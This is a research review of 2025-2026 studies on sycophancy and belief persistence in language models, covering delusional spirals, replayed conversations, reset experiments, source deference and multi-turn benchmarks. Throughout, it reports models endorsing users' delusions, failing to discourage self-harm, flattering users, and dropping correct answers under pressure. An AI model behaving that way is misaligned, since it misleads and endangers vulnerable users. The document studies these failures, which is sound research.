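*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to show that sycophancy can cause a delusional spiral even in a rational user, modeled as an ideal Bayesian who updates their beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes.

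A user can reason correctly and still come to believe a false theory if the chatbot's evidence is false or one-sided. Suppose the user starts out 10% sure of the theory, which means odds of 1 to 9. The chatbot presents five pieces of evidence for it, and the user takes each to be twice as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. The odds double five times, to 32 to 9, and the user is now 78% sure.

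A model that invents supporting facts to continue a story would mislead the user just as much as a sycophantic one. Sycophancy also creates a feedback loop, in which the chatbot's errors favour what the user already suspects, and do so more strongly as the user becomes surer. A spiral in the user's beliefs is therefore poor evidence that the model has become committed to any claim or story.

### Replaying real conversations to newer models

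Researchers can test the effect of conversation length only by varying it themselves. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) did this in *DelusionEval*, using excerpts from 18 users' conversations in the same collection of logs. They selected 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages that showed one or more of 16 chatbot behaviours. At each of the user's messages, a newer model wrote a reply, and a judge model checked it for the behaviour. The next test continued from the original conversation rather than the new reply, so no model ever read its own replies.

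These are some of the rates for three of the behaviours:

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Dismissed counterevidence | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 85.4% | 22.4% | 28.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 6.9% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 5.7% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 4.4% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 1.0% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 0.2% | 70.0% |

The original chatbots endorsed delusions the most, partly because the researchers had picked excerpts in which they behaved badly. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, yet it endorsed far fewer delusions when it answered the same messages again. The real users may also have had standing instructions or stored memories that the replay lacked.

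Dismissing counterevidence comes closest to persistence, since it means explaining away something that conflicts with the story. The newer models rarely did it, even in conversations where the original chatbot had. In one published example, a user remarked that a memory involving a car had never happened and wondered whether it was an implanted vision. A Grok model agreed at once and explained what the implant was for. Like the lighthouse fire, this explanation kept the story consistent and added to it, but here the user had first suggested that the vision was implanted.

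Moore and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 up to 400 additional messages from before each excerpt. With 350 additional messages, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of its replies when a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%. It also produced more delusional content and discouraged violence less often.

A longer history usually contains more bad replies to imitate, and this alone could have caused the change. To separate the two, the researchers fitted the equation

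y = α + β₁ · (N / 100) + β₂ · (p / 0.1) + ε,

where y is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, N is the number of added messages, p is the share of earlier chatbot replies that showed the same behaviour, and ε is the remaining error. β₁ then estimates the effect of 100 more messages when p stays the same. It was about +6 percentage points for romantic, friendly or exclusive attachment to the user and +4 for delusional content. For discouraging harm, it was about −4. For sycophancy and for encouraging harm, it was indistinguishable from zero.

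Imitation of earlier replies therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. A growing tendency to flatter doesn't explain it well either, since flattery didn't increase with length. But as in the experiment with Lee, agreement with a delusion was counted as delusional content, so the sycophancy score left out the kind of sycophancy that matters most. The added messages also gave GPT-5.4 more information about the user and the story, and p doesn't measure the effect of that information.

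GPT-5.4 got worse with more history, whereas the older GPT-5.2 Instant got better, perhaps because the tests started at different points. GPT-5.2 improved between no history and 50 turns, when the context first contained enough information to show that Lee was unwell. GPT-5.4 usually started with a good part of a 20-message excerpt, which already contained such clues. Early history may help a safer model recognise a delusion, while hundreds of further messages may gradually make its responses less safe. Claude's safety score would fit this pattern, since it peaked at 50 turns and was somewhat lower at 116. Nobody has yet tested one model all the way from no history to hundreds of messages.

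Extended reasoning, which protected some models from their own arithmetic mistakes, helped little here. It lowered GPT-5.4's rate of delusional content by 2.6 points, a difference that could be chance. The largest Qwen3.5 model's written reasoning may explain why, since it frequently justified the model's replies by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play. In one case, the model wrote that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the narrative it was alive through the user's love. It then answered in character.

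### One side of a story

In all of these conversations, the model's only information about events comes from the user. A one-sided account might shift its judgment even if the user never asks for agreement. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence from outside the clinical setting. Four models judged who was at fault in 2,939 personal conflicts, and the researchers then rewrote the accounts in 11 ways.

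Changing the point of view altered the verdict in 24.3% of cases, compared with 10.8% for cues openly meant to persuade the model and 7.5% for superficial edits. The figure for superficial edits is within the 4% to 13% of cases in which the models' verdicts were inconsistent even without edits. Verdicts that initially blamed nobody were the least stable, and 30.2% of them changed across all the forms of rewriting.

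The models had not committed to a verdict in any earlier reply, so a story can evidently influence a model's judgment without prior commitment. Sycophancy is harder to rule out, because the narrator of a first-person account is also the person asking for the verdict, and the model may be responding to that person as much as to the story.

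## What remains after a false claim is withdrawn

Sycophancy is easier to tell from narrative lock-in after a user takes back a false claim. While the user insists on a wrong answer, a model may repeat it because it tends to agree with users. Once the user says the answer was wrong, that same tendency should lead the model to drop it. If the model still favours the answer, the cause is more likely to be the text left in the conversation than the user's wishes.

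### Pressing a wrong answer, then taking it back

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) used multiple-choice questions to test what remains after a user withdraws a false claim. The user backed a wrong option in three increasingly confident messages, from a tentative suggestion to "The correct answer is definitely" followed by the option. The model answered after each one. The user then asked it, first hesitantly and then firmly, to ignore the earlier preference and answer from factual knowledge. The test covered seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. It used 500 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions from many academic subjects.

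The main measure is the *hysteresis gap*. (Hysteresis is a term from physics for a state that depends on what happened earlier.) If w is the wrong option that the user backed,

gap = P(w | after the reset) − P(w | clean context).

The subtraction is necessary because models sometimes favor a wrong option even without pressure. On MMLU-Pro, for example, Mistral-7B gave the wrong option an average probability of 0.091 in a clean context, 0.915 under the strongest pressure and 0.750 after the reset. The gap is 0.750 − 0.091 = 0.659, and the reset undid about a fifth of the increase. In one published example, Qwen2.5-1.5B was asked who objectively makes the best burgers. It chose the option saying that people disagree in a clean context, but chose McDonald's after the pressure and the reset.

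The gap averaged 0.303 across the 14 pairs of model and benchmark, but it differed a lot between benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, four of the seven models had gaps below 0.04. On MMLU-Pro, every gap was at least 0.18, and Qwen2.5-14B did no better than the 7-billion-parameter version. The models knew far fewer of the MMLU-Pro answers, which may have made them easier for the conversation to influence.

Shnaidman also tried other ways of undoing the pressure and counted how many of the 14 pairs returned to their behaviour in a clean context:

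| What changed before the final answer | Pairs restored |
|---|---|
| The user asked the model to ignore the earlier preference | 2 |
| The user admitted having been wrong | 2 |
| The standing instructions warned against unsupported user claims | 2 |
| The user asked the model to check the facts before answering | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaced the conversation | 11 |
| A restatement of the task, excluding the user's claims, replaced it | 12 |
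| Shnaidman deleted the conversation, or all of it before the last message | 14 |

The second row is the best evidence against sycophancy as the explanation. A user who says "ignore my earlier preference" may still hold that preference, but one who admits to having been wrong presumably doesn't. Yet admitting the error restored no more pairs than asking the model to ignore the preference.

These counts make the contrast look sharper than it is. To count as restored, a pair had to have a gap of at most 0.025, lose no more than one point of accuracy, and meet three further limits on how the model spread its probabilities. Qwen2.5-7B had a gap of only 0.011 on TruthfulQA after the ordinary reset, but it failed because its accuracy was still 3.4 points too low. Deleting the conversation was bound to work, because the model then read the same prompt as in the clean context.

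### Which part of the conversation has the effect?

The length of the conversation can't explain the gap. When Shnaidman replaced the pressure with neutral reminders to be factual over the same number of turns, the average gap was −0.007. Confident repetition didn't do harm by itself either. When the user insisted on the correct answer instead, the models gave it an average probability of 0.755 after the reset.

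Each answer was a single letter, so the models might also have been copying that letter. To check this, Shnaidman shuffled the answer letters before asking Qwen2.5-1.5B the final question. The model chose the old letter about as often as chance would predict, but it chose the old answer under its new letter in 55% of TruthfulQA questions and 60% of MMLU-Pro questions, so it was following the answer's content. With the original letters, those figures were 73% and 81%, so the familiar letter also had some effect.

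The most informative control replaced the pressure with a single mention of the wrong answer. The gap was 0.165 when the user remarked that some people bring the answer up when discussing the question. It fell to 0.072 when the user called the answer unsupported or incorrect, and to 0.046 when the user quoted it as someone's claim and warned that it was not evidence. Shnaidman concludes that mentioning the answer isn't enough to explain the full gap of 0.303. But the neutral remark produced more than half of that gap. The user had not endorsed the answer and the model had never given it, so a gap of 0.165 can arise without sycophancy or an ownership effect.

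The rest of the gap could have several causes. Under pressure, the wrong answer appeared more often, the user endorsed it, and the model usually gave it as its own. By the final question, the transcript contained several of the model's replies as well as the user's messages. Shnaidman acknowledges that the design can't separate the user's pressure from the model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier answers. The experiment therefore shows persistence, but doesn't measure how much of it comes from the model having given the answer as its own.

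Removing only some of the pressure reduced the gap but did not close it. On five pairs with large gaps, the average gap fell from 0.462 to 0.408 without the strongest message, to 0.278 without the two strongest, and to about zero without any of them. With only the user's first, tentative suggestion remaining, the gap was therefore still 60% of its original size.

### Models that recover without help

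Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, started from the moment when a model itself gave the false answer. Each model first had to answer a question correctly in two different wordings. The user then contradicted it in up to four increasingly insistent messages, the last of which appealed to authority. As soon as the model stated the false answer, the researchers saved the conversation and continued copies of it in different ways. In one test, they edited the history of 46 such conversations with Llama 3.2 3B and then asked the original question again, telling the model to disregard any earlier claims:

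| History the model could read | Correct answers out of 46 |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 16 |
| The original question and the model's correct answer | 32 |
| The original question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 |
| None | 41 |

The conversation clearly hurt Llama's performance, but the second row doesn't fit an ownership effect well. If the model gave extra weight to its own earlier answers, it should have done best when it could see a correct answer it had given earlier. Instead, it did worse than with no history, though that difference could be chance.

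Most of the other models recovered while the whole conversation was still visible, so failing to recover is not a general property of language models. In the main experiment, Qwen 3.5 4B returned to the correct answer in 93% of cases and the 9-billion-parameter version in 90%, compared with 8% for Llama 3.2 3B. Six larger models, with up to 120 billion parameters, gave 79 correct answers out of 87 with the conversation and 75 without it. Shnaidman's models may have done worse partly because they could not reliably answer many of the questions to begin with, whereas Dutta and colleagues used only questions that a model had already answered correctly twice.

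A model that fails to recover sometimes hedges or declines to answer instead of repeating the false claim. In an earlier run of the history test on five models, 68 of the 126 answers given after a full conversation were correct, 20 repeated the false answer, and 36 hedged or declined to answer. Shnaidman's models had to choose a letter, so they could not express doubt in that way.

Dutta and colleagues also varied how the false claim appeared in 167 conversations with Qwen 3.5 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. The final answer was false in 70 cases when the user asserted the claim and the model's own turn repeated it, and in 13 when both turns presented it as an unverified quotation. This resembles a test of ownership, because the model no longer stated the claim as its own answer. But the user's message also changed, and the new wording described the claim as unverified, so any of these changes could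 explain the difference.

### Supplying the right answer

Deleting a conversation is often impractical, so Shnaidman also tried keeping it and adding a passage labelled as trusted evidence. Average accuracy rose from 36.8% after the ordinary reset to 92.9%, and the share of answers that followed the user's wrong option fell from 41.2% to 4.3%. However, the evidence came from the benchmarks' reference answers, so it did much more than undo the pressure. It supplied answers that the models often got wrong even without the conversation. On MMLU-Pro, they averaged only about 37% with the conversation deleted, compared with 90% with the evidence. The result shows that a model can adopt a correct answer it is given despite a misleading history, which is easier than finding that answer by itself.

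In the experiments by Dutta and colleagues, a verified passage helped far less when the same prompt also contained another false correction, which the passage contradicted. The models then answered correctly in only 24 of 115 cases.

Some errors persist for reasons unrelated to the conversation. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) examined 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when the user asked again. Further requests corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Stating the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording.

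Starting again in a fresh context can also remove information the model needs. Dutta and colleagues tested a rule for cases where the model changed its answer. The model answered the question twice more in fresh contexts and kept the result only if the two answers agreed. This eliminated the two lasting false answers among 200 cases. But when the user's correction had been right, the number of correct final answers fell from 163 out of 200 to zero, because the fresh contexts did not include the correction.

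Telling a model to discard its earlier assumptions sometimes works. In a small test with Gemini 2.5 models, Lin, Li and colleagues (*Clarification Is Not Correction*, 2026) found that an explicit instruction to do so removed all measured traces of a misunderstanding, although most of the tasks still failed. A model's criticism of its own replies may also help. In an experiment from *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), the user told the model that it was being evaluated, and the model then criticised its earlier replies about chakras. Its internal representation of the relevant facts moved partway back towards the correct answers.

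### A stance towards the user

Earlier turns in a conversation can also leave a model with a particular attitude towards the user. Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, studied whether a model sends a user towards friends, family and professionals or presents itself as the user's only support. Standing instructions led the model to encourage dependence in some conversations and to keep its distance in others. Chen then replaced both sets of instructions with the same generic ones and continued all the conversations with identical neutral messages. To measure the model's stance without affecting it, Chen copied each conversation, added a fixed neutral message, scored the reply and discarded the copy.

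The two stances stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point scale. By contrast, a single assertion in a short conversation lost about 80% of its influence each turn. At that rate, a 60-point gap would shrink to 12 points after one turn and 2.4 after two.

That comparison is between one statement and many turns of conversation, so it exaggerates how unusual the stance is. Another of Chen's tests used the same procedure for everything it compared. Facts about the user mentioned over several turns kept 78% of their influence after the instructions were gone and the neutral messages had passed. Preferences about topics kept 58%, and the stance towards the user kept 46%. By this measure, the stance persisted no better than ordinary information from the conversation.

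The stance persisted but stopped growing after about six turns, in conversations of up to 36, whereas the replies to deluded users became worse over hundreds of messages. Even calling the stance persistent is generous, because the neutral messages contained no contradiction of it and no request to abandon it.

Chen found that waiting did not reverse a change of stance, but deleting the turns that had caused it did. This agrees with Shnaidman's results. But the deleted turns contained both sides of the conversation, so the model may have been following its own earlier replies or what the user seemed to want.

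The main tests used three small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The stance is also hard to measure. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, human raters scored 0.82 for extreme replies but about 0 for middling ones. The language models that scored the replies agreed no better on the middling ones when they were shown the whole conversation. Chen therefore relies only on contrasts between the extremes. The 60-point difference is large enough to count as such a contrast, but the method would be poor at tracking a stance that slowly moved towards the middle of the stance scale.

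### Opinions that move with the context

A long context can also pull a model away from its first answer. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on a question, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked again. The discussions lasted ten rounds and concerned moral dilemmas and requests that might be unsafe to answer. The reading consisted of up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, followed by questions on political issues. These are the shares of stated positions that changed:

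| Model | After a debate | After one-sided persuasion | After reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% |

The debates showed nearly the opposite of escalation. Two models argued opposite sides, so each model's own arguments made up about half of the transcript. GPT-5 still changed its position more than half of the time. If it had been strongly committed to text in its own turns, ten rounds of defending a view should have made it harder to persuade. However, the debates were about moral dilemmas, which have no agreed answers, so the changes could reflect good arguments from the other model or mere deference to it.

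Stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, much as Chen's stances formed within a few turns. The models' choices of action, such as which tool to use for a task, kept changing as the conversation went on. A test that measures only stated opinions could therefore miss part of the effect.

Reading seems to shift a model's opinions through the general slant of a text more than through particular facts. When Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most relevant to each political question, the shift did not consistently shrink. Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases after reading conservative texts, with or without the 200 most relevant sentences. This test was small, with ten questions and six texts. The researchers measured opinions immediately after the discussion or reading and left open how long the changes last.

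### Drift that levels off

If each reply pushed the next one further in the same direction, a model should move steadily away from where it began. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found no such runaway movement. In one of their tasks, a model had to rewrite a passage as three formal bullet points while the user pressed for a chattier style over eight turns. In another, models played customers with a fixed goal. The researchers compared each model with GPT-4.1, which read the same conversation, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

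D = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)],

where q(x) is the tested model's probability for a possible next word x and p(x) is GPT-4.1's. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they differ. For the three tested models, D fluctuated around a fairly steady level. Reminding the simulated customers of their goal lowered the average by 6% to 12%.

Dongre and colleagues explain this as an equilibrium. They fitted the line a + bD to the change in D from one turn to the next, which is zero when D = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the equilibrium was about 20.4. They interpret the negative b as a force that pulls the model back when it strays too far.

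The fit is weak evidence for such a force. Adding the current value, D, to both sides gives a prediction for the next turn of a + (1 + b)D. If b is −1, the prediction doesn't depend on D, as with random variation around a fixed average. The fitted b was −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and −2.44 for the 8-billion-parameter model with reminders. A b of −2.44 would make each departure from equilibrium change direction and grow by 44% every turn. The larger model's estimated equilibrium also rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7, although the paper describes a consistent fall. All these estimates are imprecise because an eight-turn conversation gives only seven changes to fit.

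Divergence did not keep growing, and this finding holds without the theory of an equilibrium. It counts against the idea that longer conversations inevitably amplify whatever a model said first. But D measures only how far a model differs from GPT-4.1, which read the same text. If a false claim in the conversation misled both models equally, D would not rise.

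## Whether models defer to the user or to whatever the context says

When a model adopts a user's false claim, it may be trying to please the user, or it may give weight to any claim it reads. An experimenter can't tell which from an ordinary conversation, because the person who makes the claim also receives the answer. Experimenters can separate these roles by attributing the claim to someone else, or by telling the model that the user will never see its reply.

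### The same false claim from different sources

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, did both with two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They took MMLU-Pro questions that a model had answered correctly and added one sentence supporting a wrong option. To make that option plausible, they chose the wrong answer that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked highest. They counted how often the tested model switched to it.

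In the basic version, the user said "I believe the answer is" and named the option. In other versions, the same answer came from a friend, a professor, a textbook, several experts who agreed, or a lookup tool that the model had called. Every kind of source swayed the models, but experts, reference works and tools did so far more often than the user's own belief. The user had more influence than the friend, which a tendency to please the user could explain.

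The models also responded to how good the evidence seemed. They followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a record of 90% correct answers than when it gave 50% or 20%. When the user reported a wrong answer from a tool, most models adopted it almost as often as when they had called the tool themselves. This report influenced the models more than the user's plain statement of belief did. Since both came from the user, the extra influence came from the mention of the tool.

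In another test, a professor and the user backed different wrong answers in the same prompt. The researchers also swapped which answer each one backed, so that neither had the advantage of a more appealing answer. When the models changed their answer, they sided with the more trustworthy source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin. The pattern across sources was similar when the models had already answered and the user replied "Are you sure?" before adding the claim.

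### Hiding the answer from the user

Shapira and colleagues then told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both conditions.

The models might have ignored this instruction, so the researchers added a game in which one choice earned points only if the user received the reply and another earned a fixed number either way. They report that the models identified who would see the reply and used that information when it affected their points.

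This is good evidence against flattery aimed at a particular listener, but weaker evidence against a trained habit of agreeing with users, since a habit can operate without an audience. The prompts in both conditions also specified that only factual correctness counted towards the score, so there was no stated reward for pleasing the user even when the user was watching.

### Models that resist users also resist good sources

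A model that rarely adopts users' answers may rarely change its answers for anyone. To test this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had got wrong and had the user or a credible source give the right answer. Across the original and added questions, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's answer 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%.

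Opus 5 gave an expert or a textbook only six points more credit than a user's bare opinion, while Sonnet 5 gave them 20 points more. Sonnet 5 accepts too much from users, and Opus 5 often keeps a wrong answer when a good source corrects it. A test of sycophancy alone would measure only the first problem, so Opus 5 would look much better than Sonnet 5.

Instructions to resist the user had a similar side effect. They mentioned only the user, but they also made models less likely to follow credible sources. The drops in deference to the user and to sources were closely correlated (0.87 for the four commercial models). This comparison holds the model fixed, so differences in how firmly models hold their answers can't explain it. The wording of the instructions might, since one asked for "useful disagreement", which a model could reasonably apply to a professor as well.

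Models that do change their answers don't always tell good suggestions from bad ones. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, gave 17 models medical questions with one wrong answer and the option "none of the above". If a model correctly chose "none of the above", the researchers then suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. Models often switched to right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate, which reached 50%.

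### Removing weights that support sycophancy

If following users and following other sources are the same process, damaging one should damage the other. Shapira and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They collected 512 examples for each model in which it had given in to a user, then estimated how much each weight contributed to those replies. For a weight w, the estimate is

−w · ∂ℓ/∂w,

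where ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability of the reply. A large positive value means that setting w to zero should make the sycophantic reply less likely. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the others to zero, out of billions.

Llama gave in to the user on 37.5% of new questions, down from 57.4%, and Qwen on 29.4%, down from 51.3%. Zeroing random weights of similar size had almost no effect. On most standard tests of ability, the models stayed within a few points of their original scores.

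The models also became less responsive to reliable sources, although the researchers had used no examples of such sources to choose the weights. These are the reductions in how far a claim moved the models' answers, calculated from the published shifts in log-odds:

| What the claim did | Llama, user | Llama, reliable source | Qwen, user | Qwen, reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named the right answer | 50% | 53% | 30% | 25% |
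| Named a wrong answer | 35% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| Doubted a wrong answer | 17% | 15% | 35% | 34% |
| Doubted the right answer | 11% | 13% | 39% | 41% |

The reductions are similar for users and sources in every row, so the weights were not specific to users. The researchers infer that sycophancy is a failure of in-context updating, in which the model gives a user's claim more weight than the evidence warrants.

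Removing the weights from Llama changed its response to claims that named a new answer much more than its response to claims that only cast doubt on the old one. One simpler explanation is that the weights may just draw the model towards any option the context puts forward, whatever the evidence for it. Qwen shows no such difference, so this can't explain all the results. A sentence that mentions an option without endorsing it would have helped to test this explanation, but the researchers didn't include one.

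The researchers also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. The new selection shared 39% of its weights with the original in Llama and 30% in Qwen. Selecting for plain factual recall gave an overlap of about 1%, so the shared weights don't merely help with answering questions. But when the researchers repeated the original selection with new examples of sycophancy, the overlap was 85% in Llama and 70% in Qwen. Following a user and following a source therefore share less than half as many weights as two samples of the same behaviour do. This supports the view that the two behaviours rely partly on the same weights, though some weights may be specific to following users.

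### When deference appears in training

A *base model* has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it on examples of good replies (supervised fine-tuning) and on raters' judgments (preference training). If models defer to users only because raters like agreement, deference should first appear during preference training.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 saved versions of models from five lineages, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They separated two things that a simple count of changed answers mixes together. The *gap* is how far the model's own answer a leads the option x that someone suggests, and the *push* is how much of that lead the suggestion removes:

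gap = log [p(a) / p(x)]

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it.

The model can switch to x only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and x a probability of 10%. The gap is log 8, or about 2.1, so a push of 3 is enough to make it switch. If the model starts at 99% and 0.1%, the gap is about 6.9, and the same push doesn't change its answer.

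Later training increased the models' leads by a factor of about two to twenty. As a result, when a suggestion came with the question, released models switched less often than base models, even if the push was just as large. Counting changed answers would have made the released models look less sycophantic when they only had larger leads.

Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt and ranked sources in nearly the same order as its released version. On each of four sets of questions, the researchers made ten comparisons between sources, such as a professor and a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Base and released versions agreed on which source they deferred to more in 196 of 200 cases. Training to please users can't be the origin of this deference, though later training made the differences between sources much larger in three of the five lineages.

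Mentioning an option without giving an opinion or evidence ("One of the listed options is B") had between half and all of the effect of a professor endorsing it. A neutral mention of a wrong answer also had a lasting effect in the reset experiment.

The user's sentence "I insist the answer is B" influenced the models most, more than the professor did. Insisting adds no evidence, so these models don't rank sources by reliability alone. Shapira and colleagues compared their experts with a user who only stated a belief, and a more forceful user might have narrowed the difference between them.

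The tendency to drop a stated answer developed differently. After the model answered, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that could do this test mostly kept their correct answers. Every version with later training gave up more of them. Even among the fifth of correct answers they held most firmly, the released models abandoned between 6% and 52%. The behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning. In the Tülu 3 lineage it was strongest at that stage and preference training reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

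Naming an alternative had a larger effect. When the user said "I think the answer is B" after the model had answered, the versions with later training switched on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came with the original question. Most of them switched from high-confidence answers nearly as often as from low-confidence ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that weighs evidence should switch less often when its confidence is higher. Qwen2.5 came closer to that pattern, switching on about a quarter of its highest-confidence answers and nearly all of its lowest-confidence ones.

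The timing is less settled than these results suggest. Llama 3.1, one of the base models, switched to a named alternative about half the time. Yao and colleagues also cite two other studies. Genadi and colleagues found that smaller base models dropped about half of their answers after a bare challenge, and Blank and colleagues found that this behaviour grew mainly during preference training.

A model trained only to predict text already moves towards whatever the context names, which implies that the basic ingredient of narrative lock-in exists before any training to please users. Base models' resistance to objections may also be a form of lock-in, because a model can repeat the answer letter from a few lines up without being confident in it. Later training makes models quicker to drop an answer when the user objects, so a false story should be most stable when the user never objects, as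 in the conversations with deluded users.

The cause of ownership effects is still unknown, because the researchers never presented a model's answer as someone else's. If fine-tuning teaches models to trust text in their own turns, the effects that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured should be weak or absent in base models. If the effects come from imitating speakers who stand by what they said, base models should show them too.

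### Agreement and praise

Sycophancy includes praise as well as agreement. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for separate internal signals for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. They used only questions the model could answer correctly by itself. In one example, a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model agrees and calls the user brilliant.

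For each behaviour, they averaged the model's internal activity over replies that showed it and subtracted the average over replies that didn't, which gave a direction in the space of possible activity. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for false and true agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a similarity of 0.99 on a scale where 0 means unrelated. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The similarity between the direction for praise and each of the other two stayed below 0.2 in all layers. Adding a behaviour's direction to the model's activity, or subtracting it, changed that behaviour and barely affected the other two.

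A model can therefore agree without flattering, as some did with Lee. Removing 1,000 weights also had no consistent effect on how generously models judged users' poems and arguments. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, also distinguish giving in on facts from giving in on opinions.

The separation of true and false agreement is consistent with the updating account, because a model that agrees with a claim it already knew to be true has nothing to update. But the direction for false agreement might instead reflect the model writing something it would otherwise call false, which would fit approval-seeking better than a real change of answer. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave the connection with honesty and deception open.

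### Scores from long conversations

Two tests from September 2026 measured how well models resist repeated pressure. In *SPINE*, by Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 played a confident but mistaken user who chose a new argument in response to each reply, for up to 25 turns. The test used 100 questions with a false premise and 100 that assumed a stereotype. A model "collapsed" when it asserted the false premise or stereotype as true.

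| Model | False premise, by turn 5 | False premise, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The totals for false premises include a few questions (2% to 8%) on which the model didn't state the correct position even in its first reply. The totals are cumulative and can only rise, so their rise doesn't show that pressure builds up. Of the conversations about false premises in which Sonnet 5 had not yet given in, it gave in during turns 6 to 10 in 34%, during turns 11 to 15 in 21%, and during each later block of five turns in about 7%. Either the pressure became less effective or Sonnet 5 had already given in on the questions where it was weakest.

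A model may collapse on turn 12 because it defers to the user, because it treats eleven confident messages as evidence, or because it continues a pattern of small concessions in its own turns. Tang and colleagues didn't attribute the false premise to anyone other than the user or run neutral conversations of the same length, so their score can't distinguish these causes. They also ended each conversation at the first collapse, so they couldn't see whether the model would have kept to the false claim.

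*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used gentler conversations of five user messages and five replies, and scored sympathy separately from sycophancy. Someone who has had a humiliating day deserves a kind word even if their theory is wrong, so a test that counts the kind word as giving in will overstate sycophancy. Eight current models failed on sycophancy in 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of 390 scenarios.

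Of the failures that the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, which the researchers interpret as sycophancy building up over turns. But four of the five replies come after the first, so an even spread would put 80% of failures there. The most common failure was also abandoning a sound position under pressure, which a model can do only after it has stated a position.

An instruction to put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its failures on the 110 scenarios that tested sympathy rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. Unlike the models in the source experiments, none of the eight models was ever marked down for refusing to change position when the evidence required it, with or without the instruction. The scenarios that tested this may have been easy, because a verified confession, the researchers' example of new evidence, is harder to ignore than a remark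 attributed to a professor. Still, a prompt can apparently make models less sycophantic without making them reject strong evidence.

### The case for approval-seeking

Many researchers still think models defer mainly because training has taught them to seek approval. One reason is a 2023 analysis of preference data from Anthropic, in which Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred.

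Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how such a preference changes a model. (Itai Shapira is the first author of both this paper and the one on in-context updating.) In a simplified case where all agreeing replies earn the same extra reward r over corrections, a model that agrees with a false claim with probability p before training will afterwards agree with probability

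p·e^(βr) / (p·e^(βr) + 1 − p),

where β is the strength of the training. If p is 20% and βr is 1, agreement rises to 40%. If p is 1%, it rises only to 2.7%. Preference training therefore amplifies a tendency that already exists and does little where the model is nearly certain. The deference in base models could supply that starting tendency. The theory is also compatible with the updating account, because rewards for agreement could teach a model to put too much weight on what users say.

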